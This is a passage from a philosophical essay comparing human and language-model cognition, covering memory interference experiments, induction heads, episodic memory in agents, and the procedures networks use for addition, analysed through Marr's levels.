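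This is a serious demand, but a middle-grained kind of understanding might meet it. The quantity could be how accurately a system keeps track of the situation in a story. If researchers measured this in people and in language models, and found that it explained how well each answers with only modest adjustments between them, story understanding would pass Rupert's test. If it explained people's answers but not the models', the shared word "understanding" would be like "Bell Labs research", convenient but useless for prediction. Otto's notebook could not pass because it doesn't revise anything by itself, but a language model might.

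How finely function must match may also vary between capacities. Wheeler favours a coarse standard for memory but thinks fine-grained organisation may be required for some capacities any cognitive system needs, such as generalising flexibly to new situations and getting gradually worse, instead of failing outright, when damaged or given noisy information. Programs that manipulate explicit symbols have often lacked these capacities, while neural networks seem to get them as a by-product of how they work. Clark argued in 1989 that a description of the mathematical relations between a network's units might capture what the flexible behaviour required for "true understanding" depends on. Such a fine standard need not favour humans over machines, since it could count against the older symbol-processing programs and in favour of language models, which are neural networks.

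## Memory as a test case

Rupert's test is whether scientists can extend a model of human memory to a new case by adjusting it. Memory suits the test well because psychologists have spent more than a century measuring how people learn and forget lists. Researchers have now run some of the same experiments on language models.

### What a notebook lacks

Two memories that share a cue can interfere with each other. Suppose someone learns that John is married to Sally (pairing A-B) and later that he has divorced her and married Mary (A-C). Psychologists call it proactive interference when the old pairing makes the new one harder to learn or recall, and retroactive interference when the new pairing makes the old one harder to recall.

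Rupert used the slower learning of reshuffled pairs to distinguish human memory from notebooks. This slowing is proactive interference, in which earlier learning hinders later learning. A notebook has no such interference, and it has no learning curve either, because anyone who writes the pairs down has the whole list at once.

Notebooks lack the generation effect too, which is an advantage of human memory. So the two differ even if we treat interference as a breakdown and compare notebooks only with memory that is working properly. Rupert also points to conversation, in which each speaker has to keep track of what both have said. Someone who did this on paper, flipping back through the pages before every reply, could hardly hold a conversation.

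People can't avoid such effects when they rely on memory, but they can avoid them when they use written records, so it is worth checking both whether an effect occurs in a machine and whether the machine can avoid it.

### Keeping track of the latest value

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, adapted the A-B, A-C design for language models. A model reads a stream of entries that keep giving the same categories new values, and then has to report the latest value in each category. A very short stream of this type would be:

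*tools: hammer; landform: dune; tools: ruler; landform: valley; tools: plunger; landform: plain*

The right answers are "plunger" and "plain". The real streams had 46 categories with between 3 and 400 values each, in shuffled order. The models ranged from under 1 billion to more than 600 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and included versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of values:

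accuracy ≈ *a* − *b* × log₁₀(*n*)

Here *n* is the number of values per category, and *a* and *b* vary from model to model. Accuracy falls by about *b* percentage points with every tenfold increase in *n*, so it drops about as much from 3 values to 30 as from 30 to 300. The largest models still did fairly well at 400 values, while all but one of the medium-sized models had dropped to zero. The wrong answers were mostly earlier values from the same category, as one would expect from proactive interference.

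To test whether the length of the text alone caused the trouble, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same length and varied how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly perfect with two categories and scored under 5% with all 46. That rules out length as the whole explanation, though reporting 46 answers is also a larger task than reporting two. The straight line depends on the shuffling. When the entries came in strict sequence, accuracy stayed near perfect up to a threshold that differed between models, then collapsed.

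For the human side of the comparison, Wang and Sun rely on earlier studies. These found that earlier items impair people's recall of the latest one only up to a point, after which recall levels off, apparently because people detach old associations before they take in new ones. People can also forget on request, to some extent. Telling the models to forget all earlier values changed their accuracy by less than 10 points at 100 values, and their errors then clustered around the position of the instruction. The researchers had more success when they inserted a fake exchange in which the model seemed to have already answered a question about the earlier entries, followed by what looked like a new task. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well on 150 values as it had on 30 to 45 without the fake exchange.

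### Old blocking new and new blocking old

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, used almost the same streams but asked for two values from each, the latest and the first. Asking for the latest value tests proactive interference. Asking for the first, which would be "hammer" and "dune" in the short stream above, tests retroactive interference, because anything that could interfere came later. Since the streams were identical for both questions, they could not explain a difference in accuracy.

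The 39 models that completed the test ranged from 1 billion to an estimated 2.5 trillion parameters. Average accuracy for the first value was 93.9% with 3 values per category and 96.0% with 50, then fell to 72.9% with 100, 45.5% with 200 and 24.6% with 300. Average accuracy for the latest value fell from 94% with 3 values to 3% with 300.

Chattaraj and Raj summed up each model's performance on each question as the area under its accuracy curve, with the number of values on a logarithmic scale. A model that never made a mistake would score about 188. These are four of the results:

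| Model | First value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 162.5 | 123.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 178.4 | 170.3 |

All 39 models did worse on the latest value, by 69.5 points on average. Studies of people usually find that new material disrupts memory of old material more than old material disrupts memory of new.

First-value and latest-value scores were only weakly correlated across models (*r* = 0.21), which Chattaraj and Raj take as evidence of two separate mechanisms. Two other results also suggest this. Parameter count explained about half the variation in first-value scores but only 6% of the variation in latest-value scores. The most common error on the first value was giving no answer, while on the latest value it was giving an outdated one.

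The evidence for two mechanisms is suggestive at best. With only 39 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.11 to 0.49, and the upper end of that range would not be weak. Chattaraj and Raj grant that a single process with two bottlenecks could produce the same results. Wang and Sun found that larger models resist proactive interference better, and Chattaraj and Raj attribute the difference between the two studies to their own more varied sample. Individual scores also need care, since one small Llama model got 0% on the first value with 3 values per category and 76% with 300, which is hard to believe as a measure of memory.

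The contrast with people is weaker still, because Chattaraj and Raj tested no people. They took the human pattern from the literature, and they say it depends on the procedure. For instance, longer practice on the old material can shift it towards proactive interference. In the classic experiments, people practise a short list until they know it and then learn a second one, whereas at the top level of this test a model reads 46 × 300 = 13,800 entries once. Nobody knows which way people would err on that task. A fair comparison would give people and models the same short streams.

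Claude 4.5 Opus came close to balance by resisting both kinds of interference, and the six smallest gaps in the sample all belong to Claude models. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that the bias towards early values comes from the way attention works, because later tokens can draw on early ones but not the reverse. That may partly explain the bias. But all 39 models are transformers, the type of network built on attention, and their gaps range from 8 points to 164, so something else, perhaps training, must matter a great deal. The gap was not simply shrinking as models improved, since GPT-5 still had a wide one. These models are all from 2025 or earlier, and the leading models of late 2026 could fall anywhere in the range.

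### Facts that share a person or a place

People also find it harder to recognise a fact if they have learned many others about the same person or place. Psychologists call this the fan effect, and an item's "fan" is the number of studied facts that include it. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) tested for this and six other effects, mainly in GPT-4.1. They gave the model 32 statements that each put a person in a location, then asked whether various pairs had been on the list. The false pairs recombined people and places from the true ones. Accuracy was 0.991 when every person and place appeared once, and 0.915 when each appeared twice.

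In a larger experiment with invented names, the fan went up to 20. The model still recognised 97% to 99% of the studied pairs, but it wrongly accepted 16.9% of the recombined pairs at a fan of 1 and 52.5% at a fan of 20. This resembles the result of a 1983 human study, in which false acceptances rose from 9% to 22% as the fan went from 1 to 4, while recognition of studied pairs did not consistently decline. In a 1977 study, people got worse both at recognising studied pairs and at rejecting recombined ones.

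The experiment comes close to applying Rupert's test, because psychologists have competing models of the fan effect and one can ask which of them extends. In ACT-R, a well-known computer model of human cognition, the strength of the link from a cue to a fact is

*S* − ln(fan)

where *S* is a constant. A cue with a fan of 1 has the full strength *S*, and a cue with a fan of 20 has about 3.0 less. So studied pairs should seem *less* familiar as the fan grows, whatever value *S* takes. Cao and colleagues measured how strongly GPT-4.1 leaned towards "old" as the logarithm of the probability of "old" divided by that of "new". For studied pairs this rose from about 6.6 to 8.3, and for recombined pairs from about −4.7 to 0. Changing a number in ACT-R's formula won't reproduce that. A rival family of human models, called global matching, does predict the rise. On these models, a pair feels familiar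 to the extent that it resembles everything on the list put together, so a false pair made of often-repeated parts feels familiar too. Cao and colleagues have yet to fit either model to the data in detail, but plan to.

Their other results are weaker. The false-memory test used word lists such as "bed, rest, tired, dream", after which people often remember having seen "sleep". GPT-4.1 accepted 11.4% of these missing words, compared with 5.3% of other words not on the lists. This effect is small compared with its perfect recognition of the studied words, and two smaller open-weight models rejected all the missing words. The lists come from a famous 1995 experiment, so GPT-4.1's training data may have included descriptions of them.

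Cao and colleagues count the effect of list length as a match with human memory, because GPT-4.1 got less accurate as the list grew from 32 facts to 40. People do recall less from longer lists, but this experiment tested recognition. As Cao and colleagues describe the literature, the effect in human recognition shrinks or disappears once experimenters control for factors such as attention and delay. GPT-4.1 might therefore differ from people here.

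They found no serial-position effect, the tendency of people to remember the start and end of a list better than the middle. But GPT-4.1 recognised every word in the 12-word lists, so the effect could not have appeared, and even in people it is weaker in recognition than in recall. Its absence is therefore very weak evidence about whether the model's memory is like ours.

### Attention that resembles recall

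All these experiments compare answers, and Cao and colleagues note that quite different models of memory can produce the same answers. Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, looked inside the network instead. They started from free recall, in which people study a list of words and then say them in any order. After recalling one word, people tend to recall another that was near it on the list, more often one that came after it than one that came before.

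A leading explanation is the contextual maintenance and retrieval model, or CMR. It assumes that the mind keeps a running context, a blend of recent words that drifts as new ones arrive:

**t**ᵢ = ρ**t**ᵢ₋₁ + β**t**ᵢᴵᴺ

The new context **t**ᵢ combines the old context with what the current word brings in (**t**ᵢᴵᴺ). The number β sets how fast the context drifts, and ρ keeps its overall size constant. With unrelated words and β = 0.7, the current word has a weight of 0.7 in the context, the one before it 0.5 and the one before that 0.36. Each studied word becomes linked to the context present when it arrived. Recalling a word brings back that context, which resembles the contexts of neighbouring words, so a neighbour tends to be recalled next. If β were 1, the context would contain only the latest word, and people would recite the list in order.

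The attention operation in a language model consists of many heads, each of which weights earlier tokens in its own way. Some of them are "induction heads". If a text contains "light cat table water" and later "light cat", an induction head at the second "cat" attends to the word that followed the first "cat" and raises the probability of "table". Ji-An and colleagues gave models random sequences, each followed by a repeat, and recorded where such heads attended during the repeat. Attention was strongest just after the matching word and fell off on both sides, more steeply backwards than forwards, which is also the pattern in human recall.

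They then fitted CMR to the heads by adjusting four parameters, including β for study and β for recall. Across 12 models, the average squared error for the top induction heads was between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with about 1.0 for a bell-shaped curve with the same number of parameters. The best-fitting values of β were also in the range that fits people. Disabling the 10% of heads most like CMR generally harmed a model's use of earlier text more than disabling the same number at random.

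This result comes closer than any other on memory to passing Rupert's test, because a model built for people fitted a machine after its parameters were changed. The success is still limited, because the human curve describes which word people say next, while the fitted curve describes where one attention head attends. CMR also updates its context word by word, which is not how the simplest induction heads get their information about position. Ji-An and colleagues caution that other heads may compensate when some are disabled, and that the CMR-like heads may matter for reasons unrelated to their resemblance to memory. The models were also small, the best known being GPT-2, Qwen-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, so the findings may not carry over to systems hundreds of times larger.

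Later papers have proposed a link between these heads and interference but have not tested it. Wang and Sun suggest that a head that has latched on to A-B might resist A-C. This is plausible because, after the word "tools", an induction head finds every earlier "tools" in the stream, and each supports a different answer. Chattaraj and Raj recommend disabling heads in open models to test whether attention causes the bias towards early values.

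### Agents built to remember events

Boyle and Blomkvist (2024), in *Elements of episodic memory*, reviewed artificial agents whose designers drew on human episodic memory, the memory for particular past events. The older designs resembled Otto's notebook. SOAR, for example, copied each state of the agent into a store and retrieved it by a partial match, without selecting, altering or recombining anything. Human episodic memory seems to do all three, which is why many psychologists call it constructive.

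Some other systems do recombine memories. Researchers asked the humanoid robot iCub to build the tallest tower it could from a set of blocks. It had previously encountered each block with only one other, so it had to combine parts of separate episodes, much as people do in experiments where they imagine a scene from several memories. Another network stores pictures in compressed form and fills in the missing pixels when it retrieves them. It works from left to right, one pixel after another, whereas people probably reconstruct a scene by weighing what they remember against what they expect.

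Replay is a similar case. During sleep and rest, the hippocampus reactivates patterns from earlier experience, which seems to help fix them in long-term memory. In 2015, an agent learned to play Atari games partly by training on random moments from its past games, and later versions replayed surprising moments more often. People also tend to remember emotionally charged events, but human emotion includes far more than surprise at a reward. Boyle and Blomkvist conclude that whether such systems resemble human memory depends on how detailed the comparison is.

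Many researchers who study animals avoid saying that animals have episodic memory, because nobody knows whether animals relive the past. AI researchers use the term freely, which makes their systems sound more human than the evidence warrants. Boyle and Blomkvist propose using "event memory" instead, a term already used for animals. It covers explicit records that combine several details of a past event, with or without features such as a sense of reliving it.

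Event memory is broader than human episodic memory, but much narrower than "storing information for later use". It would still have to support predictions. Boyle and Blomkvist suggest it might, because agents with event memory seem to learn faster in new surroundings where rewards are rare, and biological episodic memory might have evolved for the same reason. They don't claim to have shown this. Researchers would first have to separate the memory store's contribution from that of the rest of the agent, and check that the agent is a good model of an animal.

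Human episodic memory may not be a sound scientific category either. On one popular view, people use a single system for simulating events both to remember the past and to imagine the future. If so, there may be no processes specific to memory that could support generalisations about it, in which case episodic memory would no longer be a scientific category. *Eliminating episodic memory* (2024) presents this argument and argues against it, citing recent evidence of mechanisms that seem specific to remembering. Sceptics who hold machines to the standard of human episodic memory need that defence to succeed.

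### Context, weights and notes

A language model can hold information in its context window, in its weights, or in files it saves, and a conclusion about one need not apply to the others.

The experiments mostly concern the context window. Nothing in Rupert's test excludes a machine merely for being made differently. Even a detailed functional property can occur in both, as when a person and a robot locate a sound using the distance between two receivers. The question is how far a model of one extends to the other, and the averages that Chattaraj and Raj report allow a rough try. Suppose that all the values in a category compete, and that the right one is *w* times as strong as each of its rivals. Accuracy with *n* values should then be

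*w* / (*w* + *n* − 1)

An accuracy of 94% with 3 values requires *w* to be about 31. For 300 values, the formula then predicts 9%, not far from the 3% measured for the latest value. But for the first value, it predicts 39% with 50 values, and the measured accuracy was 96%. Simple competition with one change of strength can't account for accuracy on both questions. This is a crude calculation on averages of very different models, and a serious attempt would fit each model separately, alongside people who had read the same streams.

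Even so, the context window is a much better candidate for memory than Otto's notebook. It shows interference, and telling the model to ignore the old values hardly helps. Some differences from people, such as whether old or new items have the advantage, look like differences in parameters. Others may need a new component, such as whatever lets human recall level off while the models' recall keeps getting worse. None of these experiments tested whether the context window shows the generation effect, Rupert's other main example.

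A sceptic who knew only that a system was a transformer, and so unlike a brain, could not have predicted whether its results would resemble those of o1 or Claude 4.5 Opus.

A model's weights don't change in ordinary use, so a deployed model doesn't learn new couples into them and there is no learning curve to compare. During training the weights do change, and interference runs in the opposite direction from the context window. A network that trains on a new task can lose an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. As in retroactive interference, new material displaces old, but the loss is often far more drastic than in people. According to one theory from 1995, people avoid catastrophic forgetting because hippocampal replay works new memories gradually into the cortex. Replay helps artificial networks too, but Boyle and Blomkvist point out that it works there even when the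 items are isolated data points, such as single images, so its success is no evidence that a network remembers events. A theory of human learning has been useful to engineers here, but that doesn't show that one model fits forgetting in both people and networks.

A model's saved notes behave like Otto's notebook while they sit in a file. But when the model opens the file, the contents enter its context window, where old entries can interfere with the recall of new ones. A model that logs a patient's blood pressure 300 times and rereads the whole log may report a reading from hours ago. Keeping a single line for blood pressure and overwriting it each time would remove the interference, as would running a short program that returns only the last entry. By Rupert's standard, the notes are therefore like the notebook, because any interference from them depends on how the model keeps and reads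 its file.

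## Which level of description decides

Addition is a good case for asking in what respects two processes must match to count as the same kind of cognition. The answer to 36 + 59 is undisputed, and researchers have traced some of the steps language models take to reach 95.

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that we can describe an information processor at three levels. The computational level describes the problem it solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level describes the procedure it follows and how it represents the things it works on. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out the procedure. One of Marr's examples was a cash register, whose problem is to find the total. Arithmetic describes that problem well because shoppers expect the same total in whatever order the cashier enters the items (Ku, Campbell et al., 2025, *Levels of Analysis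 for Large Language Models*). One register might add decimal digits column by column, while another converts every price to binary first. Either procedure could run on toothed wheels or on a chip. A shopper can check a bill using only the computational level, but someone repairing the register needs the other two.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds

In a 2025 study published on their website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combines a pathway that estimates the sum with one that works out the last digit. For the estimate, it treats the problem as adding something near 36 to something near 60. For the last digit, part of the network works like an entry in a memorised table, taking a 6 and a 9 and giving a 5.

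The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the trace behind that answer showed the same two pathways as before. The researchers think the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately developed its method for doing them as training adjusted its weights. So a model's account of its own method is poor evidence about the algorithmic level.

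The model uses the table entry for 6 and 9 wherever it has a 6 and a 9 to add, even if the text doesn't present them as a sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, the entry became active where an observation had begun at minute 6 and would last about 39 minutes, so the next number should be 45. It also became active in a citation of volume 36 of a journal, where the model had to work out the year of publication. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this entry with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, so the entry helps to cause the answer.

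People also memorise the one-digit table, as the researchers note, and they don't all add by carrying. Beckmann and Queloz describe adding with two rulers, where someone slides one ruler until its zero is at 36 on the other, then reads off the number opposite the first ruler's 59, without working digit by digit or carrying. Someone else might think "a bit over ninety, and it ends in 5", which is close to what Claude does. We would say all these people are adding.

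Not all language models add the way Claude 3.5 Haiku does. According to the survey in *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), researchers have found column sums and carrying inside versions of Llama with 7 billion weights. Others have found neurons that each apply a rule of thumb to sums of a certain pattern. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) contrasts these collections of heuristics with the single coherent algorithms that other researchers report. So the claim that models add differently from people is true of Claude 3.5 Haiku if the comparison is with the school method, but partly false of some other models. The 2025 survey also cites systematic failures when experimenters swapped digits or replaced them with new symbols, which suggests that the procedures in those models depended on familiar numerals.

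### The clock and the pizza

Researchers can examine procedures more closely in small networks trained on a single task. A popular task is modular addition, in which the count starts again after reaching a limit, as on a clock face. With a limit of 12, 8 + 6 = 2.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe a network that seemed only to memorise its training examples. A researcher left it training during a holiday and came back to find that it could do sums it had never seen. It had replaced the memorised answers with a compact circuit. The network gave the same answers on the training examples before and after the change, and the difference in procedure showed only in new cases.

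The first circuit researchers found in such networks is called the "clock". It places each number on a circle and adds the angles. With a limit of 12, each step is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. The angles add up to 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60, so the answer is 2.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported that other networks, built almost the same way, used a different procedure. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the steps. The network again places *a* and *b* on a circle of radius 1, but then finds the midpoint between the two points. If the points are at angles α and β, the midpoint's distance from the centre is

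|cos((α − β)/2)|

and it lies on the line through the centre at the angle (α + β)/2. That is half the sum of the two angles, so the network doubles it to get the answer. For 8 and 6, the midpoint is at 210 degrees, and doubling it gives 420 degrees, or 2 again. The distance shows how the "pizza" differs from the clock. If *a* and *b* are on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7, the midpoint is the centre of the circle and indicates no direction at all. The network can still succeed because it uses several circles with steps of different sizes, and two numbers that are opposite on one may not be opposite on another.

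Zhong and colleagues varied the size of networks and how they used attention, and found that the networks switched abruptly between the two procedures. If this is right, anyone who thinks a different procedure makes a different capacity must say that two nearly identical networks, trained on the same sums and giving the same answers, have different capacities.

But McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out one "abstract algorithm". It is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each group of neurons in these networks narrows the answer down to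 a set of candidates, and the right answer is the one that fits every group. The number of groups a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the limit. McCracken and colleagues compare the clock and the pizza to two programmers' versions of a standard search method, where the machine code differs but the method is the same.

Later that year, largely the same researchers downloaded a clock network and a pizza network from the original study and compared the activity of whole groups of neurons (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the geometry and topology of representations*). In both networks, more than 99% of the variation in a group lay in two dimensions and formed the same disc. Both also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had taken as the distinguishing feature of the pizza network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues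 conclude that both kinds of network use the same algorithm, and that the clock as first described doesn't arise naturally in training. They did find a different arrangement, shaped like the surface of a doughnut, in a network that receives the two numbers side by side instead of added together.

Researchers have described the clock and the pizza as two procedures, as two versions of one procedure, and as the same procedure in detail. The third description came from new measurements, but the second came mostly from describing the networks more abstractly. If two procedures can count as the same or different depending on how abstractly we describe them, we can't tell from the algorithmic level alone whether two capacities are of one kind. Marr's levels therefore don't remove the problem Craver raised about mechanisms. The evidence that the two networks share a procedure also comes mainly from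 one group, and from small networks that only do modular addition.

### Months on a decimal calculator

Full language models contain similar circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line for the number's size. They propose that the models add by rotating the helix, much as a clock's hand turns. The finding that small networks don't really use the clock gives some reason to doubt this proposal but doesn't refute it, because the networks and tasks are different.

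In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle with 12 positions and could find the answer by moving six places round. The same 28 neurons do the adding for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, and they use circles suited to decimal numbers, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10.

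The researchers showed this by copying the model's internal states from one problem to another. When they copied the state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model usually answered February. When they copied the state from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14, and sometimes 114.

On questions that went no more than one full cycle ahead, the model was right 82% of the time on months, 92% on weekdays and 97% on hours. Most of its mistakes were on questions where the answer passes the end of the cycle. But even on month questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, it had computed the right sum, here 30, in 63% of the tests. A teacher who saw a pupil do this would say the pupil could add but had trouble converting the total back into a month. Many people also convert months to numbers, so on this task the model's procedure is more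 like ours than you would guess from the circle of months inside it.

### Same answers or same procedure

Zenon Pylyshyn thought that a computer model explains human thought only if it reaches the same answers by the same procedure. He called this strong equivalence, and called two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, whatever procedures they use. According to *Re: Pylyshyn: Against Imagery*, a reply in a University of Southampton discussion archive, strong equivalence requires the programs to match exactly, including their internal states, but the hardware doesn't matter because Pylyshyn thought that cognition is computation.

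By the standard of strong equivalence, human and model addition are different kinds, at least when we compare the school method with Claude 3.5 Haiku's. But so are the methods of a child who carries and a child who rounds 59 up to 60. Strong equivalence is a sensible requirement for a model meant to explain how a particular person adds. If we use it to decide who can add at all, we also have to divide human addition into more than one capacity.

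It is also hard to apply, because to compare two procedures step by step, we need to know which steps are basic. Adding 6 and 9 takes one step for a child who knows the answer by heart and nine for a child who counts on from 6. Pylyshyn treated the basic operations as a separate level, the architecture on which a procedure runs. According to Varma's *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture* (2014), Allen Newell, Pylyshyn and John Anderson each proposed levels parallel to Marr's. Ku and colleagues report that Newell and Anderson would divide the algorithmic level into the algorithm and the architecture that runs it.

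Psychologists look for the steps in someone's thinking by measuring which problems take longer, what mistakes people make and what intermediate results they report. Timing is little help with a language model that answers in a single token, because the input goes through the same number of layers for every sum. But researchers can look at a model's intermediate results directly, as Feucht and colleagues did.

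The procedure matters most when the answer is wrong. A child who forgets to carry in 36 + 59 gets 85, which is ten too low. If Claude 3.5 Haiku's rough estimate were far enough off, the last digit would still be 5, but the answer could be 85 or 105. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it follows from the trace. A teacher who assumed that the model adds as children do would not expect 105.

Two systems can give the same answers by different procedures. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, criticise researchers who see a network perform much as people do and conclude that the brain uses the same algorithm. They compare a mechanical clock with a digital one. The two may show the same time all day, but someone who opened the digital clock expecting cogs wouldn't find any. The example supports the sceptic's warning against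 assuming that a model adds as we do, but not the conclusion that the model isn't adding, because both clocks keep time.

Queloz and Beckmann add that a language model may have no single procedure to compare with the human one. They cite an experiment in which researchers searched GPT-2, a small model from 2019, for a set of connections that could perform a given task on its own. In twenty searches, they found several such sets with little overlap. One of a model's procedures for a task might therefore be human-like while another is not. People also know several ways to do a sum, but Queloz and Beckmann think people's relevant abilities go together reliably enough for us to treat them as having one source.

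### The physical means

At the implementation level, human addition and model addition are different kinds, since one happens in living cells and the other on chips. Identity theorists hold that this level decides whether two processes are the same kind. For an artificial network, though, "implementation" can mean either the chips or the artificial neurons and their connections. Ku and colleagues use the second sense, so the 28 neurons in Llama belong to this level. Engineers can run the same neurons on different chips, and nobody would say that Llama adds in a different sense when they change the chip.

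Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that the physical facts should play no part in defining a capacity:

1. Suppose the definition of a capacity includes facts about how human bodies physically implement it.
2. Language models run on silicon, so they can't have the capacity, whatever they do.
3. This impossibility is "logical, rather than empirical", since it follows from the definition and no experiment could count for or against it.
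4. But whether a model has a given capacity ought to be an empirical question.
5. So we should describe capacities at the algorithmic level, leaving the physical facts out.

The argument works better against someone who simply defines addition as something brains do than against someone who claims to have discovered that a capacity depends on its physical basis. Chemists discovered that water is H2O, which gives them good reason to deny that a different liquid that looks like water is water. A sceptic could make the same kind of empirical claim about a mental capacity, but would then need evidence that the physical basis explains much of what we know about the capacity. There might be such evidence for pain, but it is hard to see what it could be for addition, since an abacus and a cash register can both be used to find a sum.

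Millière and Rathkopf choose the algorithmic level for a different reason from Pylyshyn's. They care about how general a procedure is and don't require it to match the human one. They think a model that learned a general method of adding would be competent even if people used another method, but a model that relied on a table of memorised sums would not, because it couldn't handle new ones. They call it mechanistic chauvinism to dismiss the general method because it is unlike ours.

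Physical facts can still be evidence even if the definition leaves them out. According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, cognitive scientists' evidence, such as processing times and verbal reports, can't decide between rival models of a human procedure unless the types of state in the models correspond to types of brain state. If so, psychologists have to study the brain to learn which procedure people use. We now know more about the individual steps Claude 3.5 Haiku takes to add two-digit numbers than about the steps any particular child takes, which is awkward for an argument that depends on the two being different.

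### Adding or predicting text?

At the computational level, whether the child, the cash register and the model are of one kind depends on what problem the model is solving. If it has to find the sum, as the other two do, then all three are of one kind, which seems to favour the optimist. Ku and colleagues analyse language models by their training objective, which is to predict the next token. If that is the problem, the model and the cash register solve different problems even when both produce 95.

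This way of describing the problem has led to successful predictions. A system that predicts text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where its frequency is irrelevant. "Embers of Autoregression" reports that GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when it counted the letters in a list of 30, but only 17% of the time when there were 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. When it decoded a simple cipher, it was right 51% of the time if the message was a likely sentence and 13% if it was an unlikely string of words. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and its successors can write out a count step by step, so these figures are a poor guide to what models can do now. But they are evidence that the training objective can affect how a model does a task that has nothing to do with predicting text.

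Kelly (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, agrees that the computational problem is next-token prediction, but denies that this tells us what kind of system a language model is. Kelly compares calling it a pattern matcher to calling a river "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain why rivers form the drainage systems they do. Kelly thinks that the algorithm determines what kind of system it is, and that nobody yet has an adequate account of the algorithm for language models as a whole. Research on circuits explains one behaviour at a time, and those explanations don't add up to an account of the whole model.

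In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) think that symbolic systems, such as the rules of arithmetic, describe the computational problem for both people and networks. Their reason is that language models learn from text produced by symbolic systems, including natural languages, computer code and mathematics, and people spend their lives dealing with such systems. The procedures that people and machines use to approximate the rules may be nothing like rules. The paper doesn't argue about cognitive kinds, but on its account human and model addition match at the computational level, and may also be alike at the algorithmic level in not following explicit rules.

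Thomas Griffiths and Thomas McCoy helped write both this paper and the one by Ku and colleagues, and the two descriptions are compatible. To predict what comes after "36 + 59 =" in a careful text, a system has to find the sum. Predicting text and adding differ only where the text is wrong. Suppose a model is continuing the homework of a pupil who always forgets to carry. A good predictor of text should write 85, while a system that only adds should write 95. Post-training brings the two problems closer by rewarding correct answers, whatever people tend to write.

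People, too, can be described as solving more than one problem at once. A child doing a sum in a test is finding a total, trying to please the teacher and, in the long run, doing what evolution shaped brains to do. We still say the child is adding. It seems best to distinguish the objective that shaped a system from the problem that a part of it solves in a particular task. Training shaped Llama to predict text, but we can say that the 28 neurons compute a sum because Feucht and colleagues showed how changing that sum affects the answer.

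Some critics say that people and language models also face different learning problems. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, define a learning problem by what the learner has to learn, the data it learns from and the limits on its time and memory. On this definition, a child and a model that end up with the same language may have solved different problems. Children hear at most about ten million words a year. GPT-3, from 2020, learned from 300 billion tokens, which a child would need 30,000 years to hear at that rate. Kodner and colleagues conclude that we learn about as much about human language from language models as we learn about how birds fly from aeroplanes. Griffiths and colleagues also accept that models need far more data than people, and take this as a sign that models lack some of the assumptions people bring to learning.

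The critics' point about language could also be made about arithmetic, which children learn from a few years of lessons. The objection is a strong reason not to expect findings about how children learn to add to hold for models, but a much weaker reason to deny that the two can do the same thing once they have learned. Marr himself used bird flight to explain his levels, because the principles of aerodynamics explain how wings produce lift whatever they are made of, in aeroplanes as well as birds. An engineer who knows those principles can predict that both will need more lift to carry a heavier load, but has to look at feathers and muscles to predict how a bird will land on a branch.

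## Judging competence without a human yardstick

If a system can have the same ability as people but work differently, researchers need a way to recognise that ability without relying on the system's resemblance to people. Test scores are evidence of ability, but they can mislead. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, how the speaker uses that knowledge on a given occasion.

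Most people stumble over "The mouse that the cat that the girl owned chased escaped." They can interpret each clause and could work the sentence out with a pencil, but they can't keep all the unfinished clauses in mind at once. An English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin fails because they don't know the language. To avoid assuming that machines know things as people do, Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet some standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance as how well a system's behaviour meets that standard on a given task.

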